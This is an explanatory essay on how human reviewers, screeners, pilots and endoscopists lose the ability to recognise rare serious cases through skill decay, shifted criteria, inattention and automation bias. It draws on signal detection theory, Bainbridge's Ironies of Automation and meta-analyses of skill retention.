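# How reviewers lose the skill to recognise rare serious cases, and how to keep it

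## What can go wrong when serious cases are rare?

Many organisations employ reviewers, also called evaluators, to judge cases one at a time and raise the alarm on the few that are serious. Passing a case upward for urgent action is called escalation, and an escalation is genuine when the case really is serious. Almost all cases are harmless, so a reviewer may go months without seeing a serious one, and the employer has little evidence of whether the reviewer would still recognise the next. One reason a reviewer might miss a serious case is skill decay, the psychologists' term for losing a learned ability through lack of use. There are other reasons, and they matter because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

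The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs reviewers of this kind at airport checkpoints. In its summary of 2024, TSA (2025) counted 904 million passengers and more than 2 billion carry-on items. Its officers stopped 6,678 firearms, which a separate release on guns put at 7.4 per million passengers (TSA, 2025). That is about one gun for every 300,000 carry-on items. When an officer sees a gun on the X-ray screen, the agency immediately calls the airport police, who come to the checkpoint and take the weapon out of the machine, according to a notice about Florida's airports (TSA, 2025).

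A nuclear reactor operator monitors a plant that mostly runs itself for the rare reading that means trouble. American regulations require operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Gan and Gan (2026) suggest adapting this rule for other kinds of checking in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Reviewing flagged messages is a newer job. Software scans what people write to an online service and flags messages that might, for example, show a plan to hurt someone. The reviewer reads each one and decides whether anybody needs to act. Many will be jokes, fiction, or anger that leads to no harm.

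These jobs require slightly different responses to a serious case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, distinguishes handover, in which a person takes control from a failing system, from error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. The reactor operator may have to take over the plant, while the screener and the message reviewer have to recognise the serious case and report it. Most of what follows is about recognition.

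### Two ways to lose the same cases

Prevalence is the share of incoming cases that are genuine targets. Catching a target is a hit, passing one over is a miss, and escalating a harmless case is a false alarm. The hit rate is the proportion of targets caught, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless cases escalated.

The TSA figures count only the guns that officers found. Nobody knows how many they missed, so the true prevalence is unknown too. The rate fell from 7.8 guns per million passengers in 2023 to 7.4 in 2024, which could mean that fewer people carried guns or that officers missed more of them. Nearly every job of this kind has the same problem, because somebody investigates each escalated case and discovers the false alarms, but usually nobody rechecks the cases that a reviewer has cleared.

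A reviewer's hit rate depends both on how well they can tell genuine cases from harmless ones and on how much evidence they demand before calling a case genuine. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity and the criterion. The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of seriousness that can be placed on a single scale. Genuine cases give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some harmless messages seem more serious than some real threats. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average genuine case and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is zero if the reviewer's threshold is at the midpoint between the two averages, positive if they demand more evidence than that, and negative if they demand less.

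Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas for working out d′ and c from observed rates. Turned round, they predict the rates:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The formulas follow from placing the average harmless case at 0 and the average genuine case at d′. The midpoint is then d′/2, and the reviewer's threshold is d′/2 + c. The hit rate is the share of genuine cases above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases above it.

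Take a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0, who catches 84% of genuine cases and wrongly escalates 16% of harmless ones. The reviewer might become more cautious about escalating, so that c rises to 0.5, or worse at telling cases apart, so that d′ falls to 1. The table shows the effect of each change in a stream of 10,000 cases, of which ten are genuine.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Genuine cases caught, of 10 | Harmless cases escalated, of 9,990 |
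|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 1,585 |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 | 667 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 6.9 | 3,082 |

Both reviewers miss the same share of genuine cases, so an employer who counted only misses could not tell them apart or choose a remedy. The stricter reviewer can still distinguish genuine from harmless cases as well as ever, so a course in recognising them has no lost ability to restore. A reason to act on weaker evidence would help, such as an instruction or a lower penalty for false alarms. The same instruction would work poorly for the reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen. To get back to catching 84% of genuine cases, this reviewer would have to lower c to −0.5 and escalate half of all harmless cases.

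A manager who sees the escalated cases but not the missed ones could also mistake these changes for an improvement, because the stricter reviewer escalates fewer than half as many harmless cases as before.

Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes, and that this has led to remedies that would fail if sensitivity were declining instead. They also describe radiologists in the 1940s who were puzzled to find that they classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. This addresses problems with the criterion but does not help a radiologist who cannot see the lesion.

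False alarms can therefore help show whether a reviewer who misses more cases has lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. In *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on how detection falls during long spells of watching, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that, in general, lower sensitivity raises false alarms as hits fall, while a stricter criterion lowers both. This test fails when the reviewer hardly ever raised false alarms before, because a rate already near zero has no room to fall. Reviewers of very rare cases may well be in that position.

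The formulas also assume that impressions of genuine and harmless cases follow normal distributions with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread "particularly suspect". If the spreads differ, the calculated d′ can change when reviewers have only changed their criterion, which would look like a change in ability. Checking for this requires graded ratings of how sure reviewers are, because yes-or-no decisions alone don't provide enough information. The arithmetic above is best used to think clearly about misses, and using it for measurement requires more care.

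### Five causes of a miss

Sensitivity and criterion describe a reviewer's performance without explaining it. At least five different things can lie behind a missed case.

A reviewer may lose the skill of recognising serious cases. For example, a message reviewer who could once tell a serious threat from a theatrical one may stop noticing the details that distinguish them after two years without seeing a serious one. Neither rest nor a warning to be careful will restore the skill. This loss is called skill decay, and its speed varies a good deal with the task and how long the skill goes unused.

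Rarity itself can shift a reviewer's criterion, so that they need more evidence before acting. Their skill is intact, and they still notice the same details. This shift is a leading explanation of the low-prevalence effect, the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare.

Reviewers' attention may flag. Detection tends to fall during a long spell of watching, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It differs from skill decay in its timing, since a tired reviewer who misses a case at the end of a shift may well catch the same case the next morning. Skinner and Giesbrecht object that researchers have used the word "attention" loosely to cover several different failures, partly because so many experiments recorded only detection rates.

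Reviewers may also defer to software that has already sorted the cases, accepting its advice, or the absence of a flag, without much checking. This is usually called automation bias. Gan and Gan, drawing on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, note that people with an imperfect aid miss problems that it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice, that experts do so too, and that training and instructions have not prevented it. A deferential reviewer might judge the same case correctly with the software switched off.

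Last, the reviewer may not have followed the current situation. Even a skilled, rested and independent-minded reactor operator who has just walked into the control room does not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour. A message reviewer who sees one line of a conversation several hundred lines long has much the same problem, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Such a reviewer needs context, or time to gather it.

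These causes do not correspond one-to-one with the two numbers. Skill decay lowers d′, but so does missing context, since a reviewer with less information is worse at telling cases apart. Lapses of attention make the numbers even harder to interpret. If the reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 drifts off during 18% of cases and lets those through unread, hits fall to 69%, as in the table, and false alarms fall to 13%. Anyone who put those rates into the formulas would get a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become somewhat less able and somewhat more cautious. The reviewer's ability and caution were unchanged on the cases they read.

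The numbers narrow the possible explanations for poor performance, but choosing among those left usually requires retesting the reviewer under different conditions. Testers can check how the reviewer performs when rested, without the aid, with the full background, or after being told that half the cases are genuine. If performance recovers, the reviewer still had the skill. If it stays low under all of these conditions, the skill has probably decayed, provided the reviewer once had it. A reviewer who never learned to recognise serious cases will also fail every one of these tests.

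### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London gave the best-known account of how a job can undermine the ability it depends on. Bainbridge wrote about process industries, such as chemical works and power stations, where computers were taking over control from human operators. According to Strauch's 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators altogether because operators make errors.

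Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that removing human operators does not work, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people an odd assortment of remaining tasks: watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation has removed the ordinary work that used to prepare people for it.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, the experienced operator's manual skill declines towards the beginner's level. Operators who take over in this state also find it harder to diagnose problems, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a minute earlier. Something is probably already wrong with the plant, or they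 would not have needed to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge held that operators develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice would therefore have little lasting effect. Most of the operators then monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. They relied on skills from that experience, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would never have the chance to acquire them.

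Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this, so even one with all the old skill would lack a current picture of the process.

Bainbridge also wrote, citing laboratory work by Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators stop checking a system once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's paper therefore covers four of the five causes of a miss, all except the shifted criterion.

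Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, but warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training. Gan and Gan have since built an economic model of the same idea. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre automatic checker detects 87% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99% and 21.5%, because the organisation has sensibly stopped paying for practice that it seldom needs. The model assumes that skills fade without practice, so these figures show how the incentive works but are not evidence that skills do fade.

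Bainbridge did not measure any operator before and after automation either. The paper argues from other people's findings, and the findings on whether people notice faults better when they are in control themselves are mixed. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Bainbridge reported a study by Ephrath and Young in which overall control was better by hand when there was a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, where relief from routine work can free a person to think.

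It is also unclear how far Bainbridge's argument applies beyond the control room. Bainbridge's operators had lost the routine work itself, whereas a baggage screener still looks at bags all day but rarely sees a gun. The argument applies most directly to a reviewer whose software clears the easy cases before anyone sees them, since that reviewer has lost part of the daily practice. For a reviewer who still judges hundreds of harmless cases a shift, its relevance depends on whether judging harmless cases exercises the same skill as recognising a serious one. Bainbridge touched on this only in passing, remarking that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of thinking about the process as part of their normal work.

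## How fast do unused skills decay?

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. Psychologists have been measuring this loss since the early 1900s, using much the same experiment. They train people on a task to a set standard, such as one run without an error, and record their scores. The trainees then go without practice for a retention interval, which may last a day or a year, and take the test again. The drop in score is the measure of decay.

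One experiment may count errors and another seconds, so researchers who want to combine them convert each drop into a common unit, Cohen's d:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If trainees average 80 points after training and 70 six months later, with a standard deviation of 10, Cohen's d is −1. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee at the retest does worse than 84% of the group did just after training. Cohen's d, which here compares a group's scores on two dates, is different from the d′ of signal detection theory, so a loss of 0.7 in Cohen's d can't be subtracted directly from a reviewer's d′.

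### Estimates from hundreds of experiments

The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Arthur and colleagues reported that the loss grew from a d of −0.01 just after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use. At −1.4, the average person does worse than about 92% of freshly trained people. Arthur and colleagues instead described people as performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller than it is.

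In their breakdown by length of gap, decay doesn't increase steadily between those two end points. They set aside 11 extreme results, and half of the remaining 178 came from gaps of one to seven days, where the average d was −1.01. It was −1.52 for gaps of one to two weeks, but only −0.65 for gaps of one to three months. For gaps of more than a year, their table gives −1.27, based on three data points, while their summary gives −1.4. Forgetting should increase with time, so the variation probably comes from differences in the tasks tested at each interval. The 1998 figures are good evidence that unused skills decay, but they don't give a monthly rate.

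To estimate how fast skills decay, Tatel screened more than 20,000 sources and kept 457 for a doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). Tatel and Phillip Ackerman then published the analysis, which covers 1,344 effect sizes, as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). Arthur and colleagues had sorted the periods without use into eight bins. Tatel and Ackerman instead treated time as continuous and fitted a straight line relating the size of the loss to the number of months without use, giving more weight to more precise results. They fitted separate lines for accuracy (errors or percentage correct), speed, and scores that combine the two.

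On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed and mixed scores by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

At first sight the numbers for accuracy don't fit together. Training had improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so half the gain is about 0.75, and 6.5 months at 0.08 a month comes to only 0.52. The rest comes from the starting point of the line, which is already at a loss of 0.25 when the gap is zero. In Tatel's dissertation, which used almost the same data, the predicted losses after t months are:

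accuracy: 0.25 + 0.08t

speed: 0.14 + 0.06t

mixed: 0.58 + 0.06t

Training had raised speed by 1.89 standard deviations and mixed scores by 2.47. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, followed in brackets by the share of the training gain lost, which is the loss divided by the matching gain. Some entries differ slightly from the results of the formulas above because the table uses slopes with more decimal places.

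| Time without use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.33 (22%) | 0.20 (11%) | 0.64 (26%) |
| 6 months | 0.72 (48%) | 0.52 (28%) | 0.96 (39%) |
| 12 months | 1.18 (80%) | 0.90 (48%) | 1.33 (54%) |

The loss at zero months is odd, since no time has passed in which to forget. Tatel included only gaps of at least a day, so this part of the line is an extrapolation. If skill falls steeply in the first days and more slowly afterwards, a straight line through the results would start too low. Tatel also tried curves. These fitted better for accuracy, but they showed skill rising again at some gap lengths. That makes no sense without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.

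A straight line can't be right for very long gaps either. The accuracy line falls to the level of an untrained beginner after about 16 months, and few people who learned to type or drive would expect to lose the whole skill in that time. Also, only 29 of the 493 retention intervals behind the main estimates were longer than six months, while 44% were shorter than a week. The bottom row of the table is therefore much less reliable than the top one.

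The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The length of the gap explained only 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy loss, and 5% in speed loss. At six months the average accuracy loss is 0.72, but the true loss varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.65. If that variation is roughly normal, about one study in eight would find no loss, and one in six would find a loss of more than 1.37. Accuracy and speed may well decline at the same rate despite the apparent difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the monthly loss is 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.11 for speed.

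Tatel found that accuracy on real-world tasks, such as medical procedures, declined 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly than accuracy on artificial laboratory tasks. Complex tasks tended to hold up better than simple ones, though the evidence was patchy. Even occasional use during the gap slowed the loss of accuracy. Staff who do complex, real-world work and sometimes use the skill might therefore lose it more slowly than the rates in the table.

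### From hands to judgement

The 2025 rates apply to skills that involve a significant physical action, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe or keeping a control stick on a moving target. Tatel left out multiple-choice tests because someone may recognise the right action without being able to perform it. Letter detection and visual search, which earlier meta-analyses had included, also did not qualify.

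That is a sensible way to study surgeons, but it leaves out most of what a reviewer does. A baggage screener's work is visual search. A message reviewer has to recognise a serious threat, and the only physical action is a click. Anyone who says that such a reviewer will lose half the benefit of training in six or seven months is drawing a conclusion about judgement from evidence about manual skills.

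To illustrate the inference, suppose training raises a message reviewer's d′ from 1 to 2, the criterion stays at zero, and the gain fades as in the accuracy column of the table. The reviewer would catch 84% of genuine cases when freshly trained, 78% after six months without practice and 73% after a year. The false-alarm rate would rise from 16% to 22% and then 27%. On these assumptions the loss is serious but gradual, and an employer who sees only a handful of genuine cases a year would be unlikely to notice it from the hit rate.

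The 1998 review included cognitive tasks, which Arthur and colleagues defined as those involving perception, mental operations, problem solving and decision making. The average d was −1.15 for cognitive tasks and −0.75 for physical ones. It was −1.00 when experimenters measured accuracy and −0.32 when they measured speed. A reviewer's work is cognitive and depends mainly on accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that reviewers would lose more skill than the average trainee.

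It is less clear how much more cognitive skills decay than physical ones, or how fast. Arthur and colleagues pooled gaps of all lengths for these comparisons, so a difference between cognitive and physical tasks could partly reflect how long experimenters waited before retesting each. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data. The cognitive category was also very broad and, according to Tatel, included memorising nonsense syllables. How quickly people forget those is weak evidence of whether a trained reviewer will still recognise a credible threat a year later.

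Tatel tried to redo the 1998 analysis using only studies published by 1998 and only skills with a motor component. For gaps of a week or less, Tatel found an average d of −0.13 for accuracy, while Arthur and colleagues had found −1.01. Much of the steep early loss in the older review may therefore come from tasks that involve remembering facts or symbols. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two collections of studies also differed in other ways.

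Tatel also describes a later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013), limited to training that organisations might use. Performance declined on tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands (d = −0.35) and improved slightly on tasks with low cognitive and high physical demands (d = 0.23). The direction agrees with the 1998 review, but the cognitive loss is less than a third as large. None of the gaps studied exceeded 180 days. The two analyses make it unlikely that judgement is immune to decay, or even that it decays more slowly than manual skill, but they provide almost no measurement of how fast it decays over a year or two.

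Two smaller comparisons in the 1998 review are more directly relevant to reviewers. People lost slightly less when they had to recognise a correct answer than when they had to recall it (−0.85 against −0.96), which is mildly encouraging for anyone whose job is recognition. They lost far more when the setting or procedure of the retest differed from that of the original test (−2.07 against −0.94). The larger loss is based on only four data points, so its size means little. But the concern still applies to reviewers, who may learn from clear examples in a classroom and then meet a serious case in an ordinary queue.

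### Why published rates mislead

*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (Ackerman and Tatel, 2024) shows that different ways of measuring and analysing performance lead to biased conclusions about decay, especially when people relearn the task during a retest. Ackerman and Tatel trained 150 people and retested them a month later on four tasks: two simulations of air traffic control, and two versions of a task in which people search for items they hold in memory. The search tasks are closer to a reviewer's work than most tasks in this field.

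Relearning during a retest makes the measured loss of skill too small, as an invented example shows. A trainee who scored 90% at the end of training returns after six months and scores 70% on the first block of questions, 80% on the next and 88% on the last. An experimenter who averages the three blocks gets 79% and reports a loss of 11 points. The trainee had lost 20 points on arrival but regained most of them through practice during the test. Tatel's dissertation used the first trial of the retest wherever the original study reported it, but many studies give only an average over several trials.

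Reviewers of rare cases don't usually get a few practice cases just before a serious one, so what matters is how well they do on the first trial after a period without practice. Published averages that include later trials will therefore tend to understate the relevant loss of skill.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem over longer periods. If an experimenter tests the same people at one month and again at six, the one-month test also gives them practice, so the six-month result doesn't show the effect of six months without practice. Tatel suggests using separate groups, with one returning only at one month, another only at six months and a third at both, but few experimenters do this.

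On most tasks, people can make fewer mistakes by slowing down, or finish sooner by accepting more mistakes. A trainee who returns after a year and works more cautiously may be just as accurate as before but take twice as long. An experimenter would conclude that the skill was intact or that it had collapsed, depending on whether they recorded only accuracy or only speed. As with the criterion, one measure can change because the person has lost ability or because they have chosen a different balance between speed and accuracy. Tatel found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month more when the experimenters' instructions had stressed speed, or both speed and accuracy, than when they had stressed accuracy alone.

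Two studies can report different values of Cohen's d because they used different formulas, which vary in how they treat repeated tests of the same people. Tatel compared three of these formulas in simulations. When people's scores on the two tests were strongly correlated, at 0.8, the average d was −1.07, −1.62 or −2.59, depending on the formula.

Finally, published results may not represent everything researchers find. In the theses, technical reports and other unpublished work that Tatel collected, accuracy declined more slowly over time than in published studies. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations a month, about as large as the average monthly rate itself. The published rate might therefore be too high, but the unpublished studies had a larger average loss overall (0.53 against 0.35).

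### Training past the first success

A trainer who stops at the first perfect run has probably stopped too early, because people often continue to get faster and need less attention for the task after their accuracy reaches its ceiling. Overlearning means deliberately practising beyond the set standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to reach the standard, five more count as 50% overlearning.

Arthur and colleagues list several reasons why the extra practice should help people retain a skill. Repetition strengthens the link between a situation and the right response, gives the trainee more feedback, and makes the response more automatic, so it takes less effort. It also builds confidence, which may reduce anxiety at the retest. A simpler reason is that two trainees may both score 100% even though one knows the material better and can forget more of it before making a mistake. Part of the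 benefit of overlearning may therefore be that trainees know more to begin with, and a retest score can't distinguish that from slower forgetting.

The evidence that overlearning improves retention is reasonable but not uniform. In 1992, Driskell, Willis and Copper pooled the experiments on overlearning and found a moderate improvement in retention, which Tatel gives as d = 0.63. In a 1982 experiment by Schendel and Hagman, people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between degrees of overlearning, but they could hardly test the idea because, for 83% of their data points, the original study had either used no overlearning or reported nothing about it, and the rest covered a narrow range.

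Tatel doubts that the number of extra attempts is the right measure. In a well-known account by Fitts and Posner (1967), learners first work out the rules of a task, then apply them with fewer and fewer mistakes, and eventually perform it quickly with little conscious effort. Tatel suggests that the benefit credited to overlearning may come from reaching this last, automatic stage, which most people never reach during training. Soldiers who practise repeatedly with their weapons are an exception. On this view, five extra examples at the end of a course for message reviewers would achieve little. The course would have to continue until reviewers recognised the important signs quickly and reliably.

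### Why relearning is faster

Someone who does badly at a retest has seldom lost the whole skill. Psychologists measure what remains by "savings", which is how much less practice the person needs to return to their old standard than they first needed to reach it. If a skill took ten hours to learn and takes three hours to relearn, the savings are 70%.

Some of the earliest experimenters studied skill decay on themselves, over gaps that hardly anyone has matched since. Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. One member of another group practised typing daily for five months, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when over 80. Swift also trained two people to juggle and tested one of them again six years later. Tatel recounts that these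 people generally did worse on their first attempts than at the end of training, but relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

Under the usual theories of forgetting, a person can do badly on the first attempt after a break and still have kept some of the skill. In one theory, the memory of the skill weakens with disuse, but the learner can still build on what remains. In another, the memory survives but later learning interferes with retrieving it, and a few attempts may be enough to make it available again. In both cases, the first score underestimates what the person has kept, while an average over many attempts overestimates how well they can perform when they first return to the task.

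Both quantities matter to an employer. Savings determine how long a refresher course has to be, and the early experiments suggest that it can be a good deal shorter than the original training. The score on the first attempt determines whether a reviewer catches a serious case that arrives before the course. The early experiments each involved only one or two people learning manual skills, so they don't show how quickly a reviewer who has stopped recognising serious cases would learn to do it again.

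## Do experienced professionals lose judgement they stop using?

Most people in skill-decay experiments learned a task for the experiment and then stopped doing it, but professionals have practised for years and seldom stop altogether. More often, a machine takes over part of the job while they keep doing the rest. For example, airline pilots fly hundreds of hours a year, but an autopilot usually steers.

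### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. On average, they had nearly 18,000 hours of experience, including 623 in the past year. The researchers took away three kinds of help in different combinations: the autopilot, which moves the controls; the flight director, which shows the pilot what movements to make; and the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route. A copilot working for the researchers did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

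The pilots flew fairly well by hand with the route computer still on. During arrival under full automation, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions, and more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once. With the autopilot and flight director off, they missed 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes, and the differences could easily be chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids off. The pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy climb away from an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

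Navigation went much worse. The experimenters took away the route computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon, which all 16 had learned in training and none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still knew how to work the equipment, and that their mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

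The last part of the test is the closest to a reviewer's job. The experimenters secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made three instruments give false readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
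|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots almost always noticed the fault, but they were less reliable at following it up, even when another altimeter or heading indicator in the cockpit was working. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. The airspeed fault was harder to handle because no instrument in the cockpit showed the true speed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

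This is moderately good news for a message reviewer who only has to raise the alarm, and worse news for one who has to investigate before deciding. But the pilots knew they were in an experiment, and they faced three faults in one day, far more than they would in ordinary work. Their alertness in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of how alert they would be on a routine flight.

It is also unclear how much the pilots had lost, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group who still navigated by beacon. They inferred the loss from the pilots' past training. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better on the three faults, which disuse alone does not easily explain. Casner and colleagues suggest that this is because the airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

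They also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the route computer was on and 5% when it was off. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, and it would mean that watching attentively is a kind of practice. However, a generally inattentive pilot would also daydream more and navigate worse without having lost any skill, and a correlation among 16 people isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

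Better evidence of actual loss comes from an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), which Casner and colleagues took as their model. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying altogether and retested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. The researchers knew what the pilots could do before the break, so the drop is real, although these pilots were fresh from training rather than veterans with 18,000 hours.

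### Recent practice and long experience

The judgement that skills were "mostly intact" considered only errors large enough to matter operationally. The results look worse under stricter marking. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. Two larger projects measured how precisely pilots flew and compared that with how much they had recently flown by hand.

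For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, which led to a journal paper in 2010, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Each flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to climb away because low cloud hid the runway. None had failed the regular licence check they had just taken, yet an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak at flying by hand. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed almost perfectly with the first.

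The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the past month, three on average. Those who had flown more of these kept their speed steadier on the approach (r = −0.44), and recent practice was associated with about 19% of the variation in steadiness. Total flying hours did not predict any of Ebbatson's measures. Pilots with more career hours in older, less automated aircraft made smaller control movements in parts of the exercise, but they did not keep to the flight path or target speed any more accurately.

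Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than a long record of manual flying, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The thesis lists 12 statistically significant correlations for recent practice and six for career hours in older aircraft. However, the printed probabilities match one-sided tests for recent practice and two-sided tests for career hours. One-sided tests are easier to pass because they look for an effect only in the expected direction. With two-sided tests throughout, only five of the 12 correlations would have remained significant, including the link with steady speed.

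Pilots also have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot. Ebbatson notes that attitudes to risk and to the value of hand-flying probably influence how much of it they do. Pilots who fly well by hand may do it more often because they are good at it, so skill may increase practice as well as result from it.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared pilots whose routes, more than their own choices, gave them very different amounts of practice. A European airline's roster department randomly picked 126 pilots from short-haul and long-haul fleets to fly an approach without the autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, ahead of total experience, experience on the aircraft type and years since flight school.

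*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis by the same team, gives more detail about the pilots. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the past 30 days, while long-haul first officers had made 2.4 and long-haul captains 3.5. Within each rank, the long-haul pilots had more total hours. Long-haul first officers flew worse than their short-haul colleagues despite having about twice the experience, averaging about 7,200 hours against 3,400. Age does not easily explain the difference either, since the short-haul captains were on average six years older than the long-haul first officers.

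Pilots in the two fleets flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the larger A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that aircraft type could explain some of the difference. They also found that some pilots keep correcting small errors in the flight path, which takes effort, while others leave a small, steady error uncorrected. In the vertical direction, 78% of short-haul pilots kept correcting, compared with 57% of long-haul pilots.

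Like a reviewer's criterion, a pilot's tolerance for error can affect performance separately from skill. A pilot who tolerates a small error may be unable to correct it, or may not think it worth the trouble. Haslbeck and colleagues expect that pilots could change their approach if told to, although everyone in the experiment already had instructions to fly as accurately as possible. Lack of practice may well have affected both how well the long-haul pilots could fly and how much effort they were willing to make.

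### Endoscopists after the software arrives

Colonoscopy is closer to a reviewer's work than flying is. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many hospitals now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It is roughly a product of two things:

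detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one

Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and an endoscopist finds one in 71% of those patients. The detection rate is 28.4%. It would fall to 22.4% if the endoscopist became less thorough and found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who have them, or if the endoscopist stayed as good as ever but only 31.5% of patients had one. The detection rate alone cannot show which has happened. It also does not count false alarms, so it cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion.

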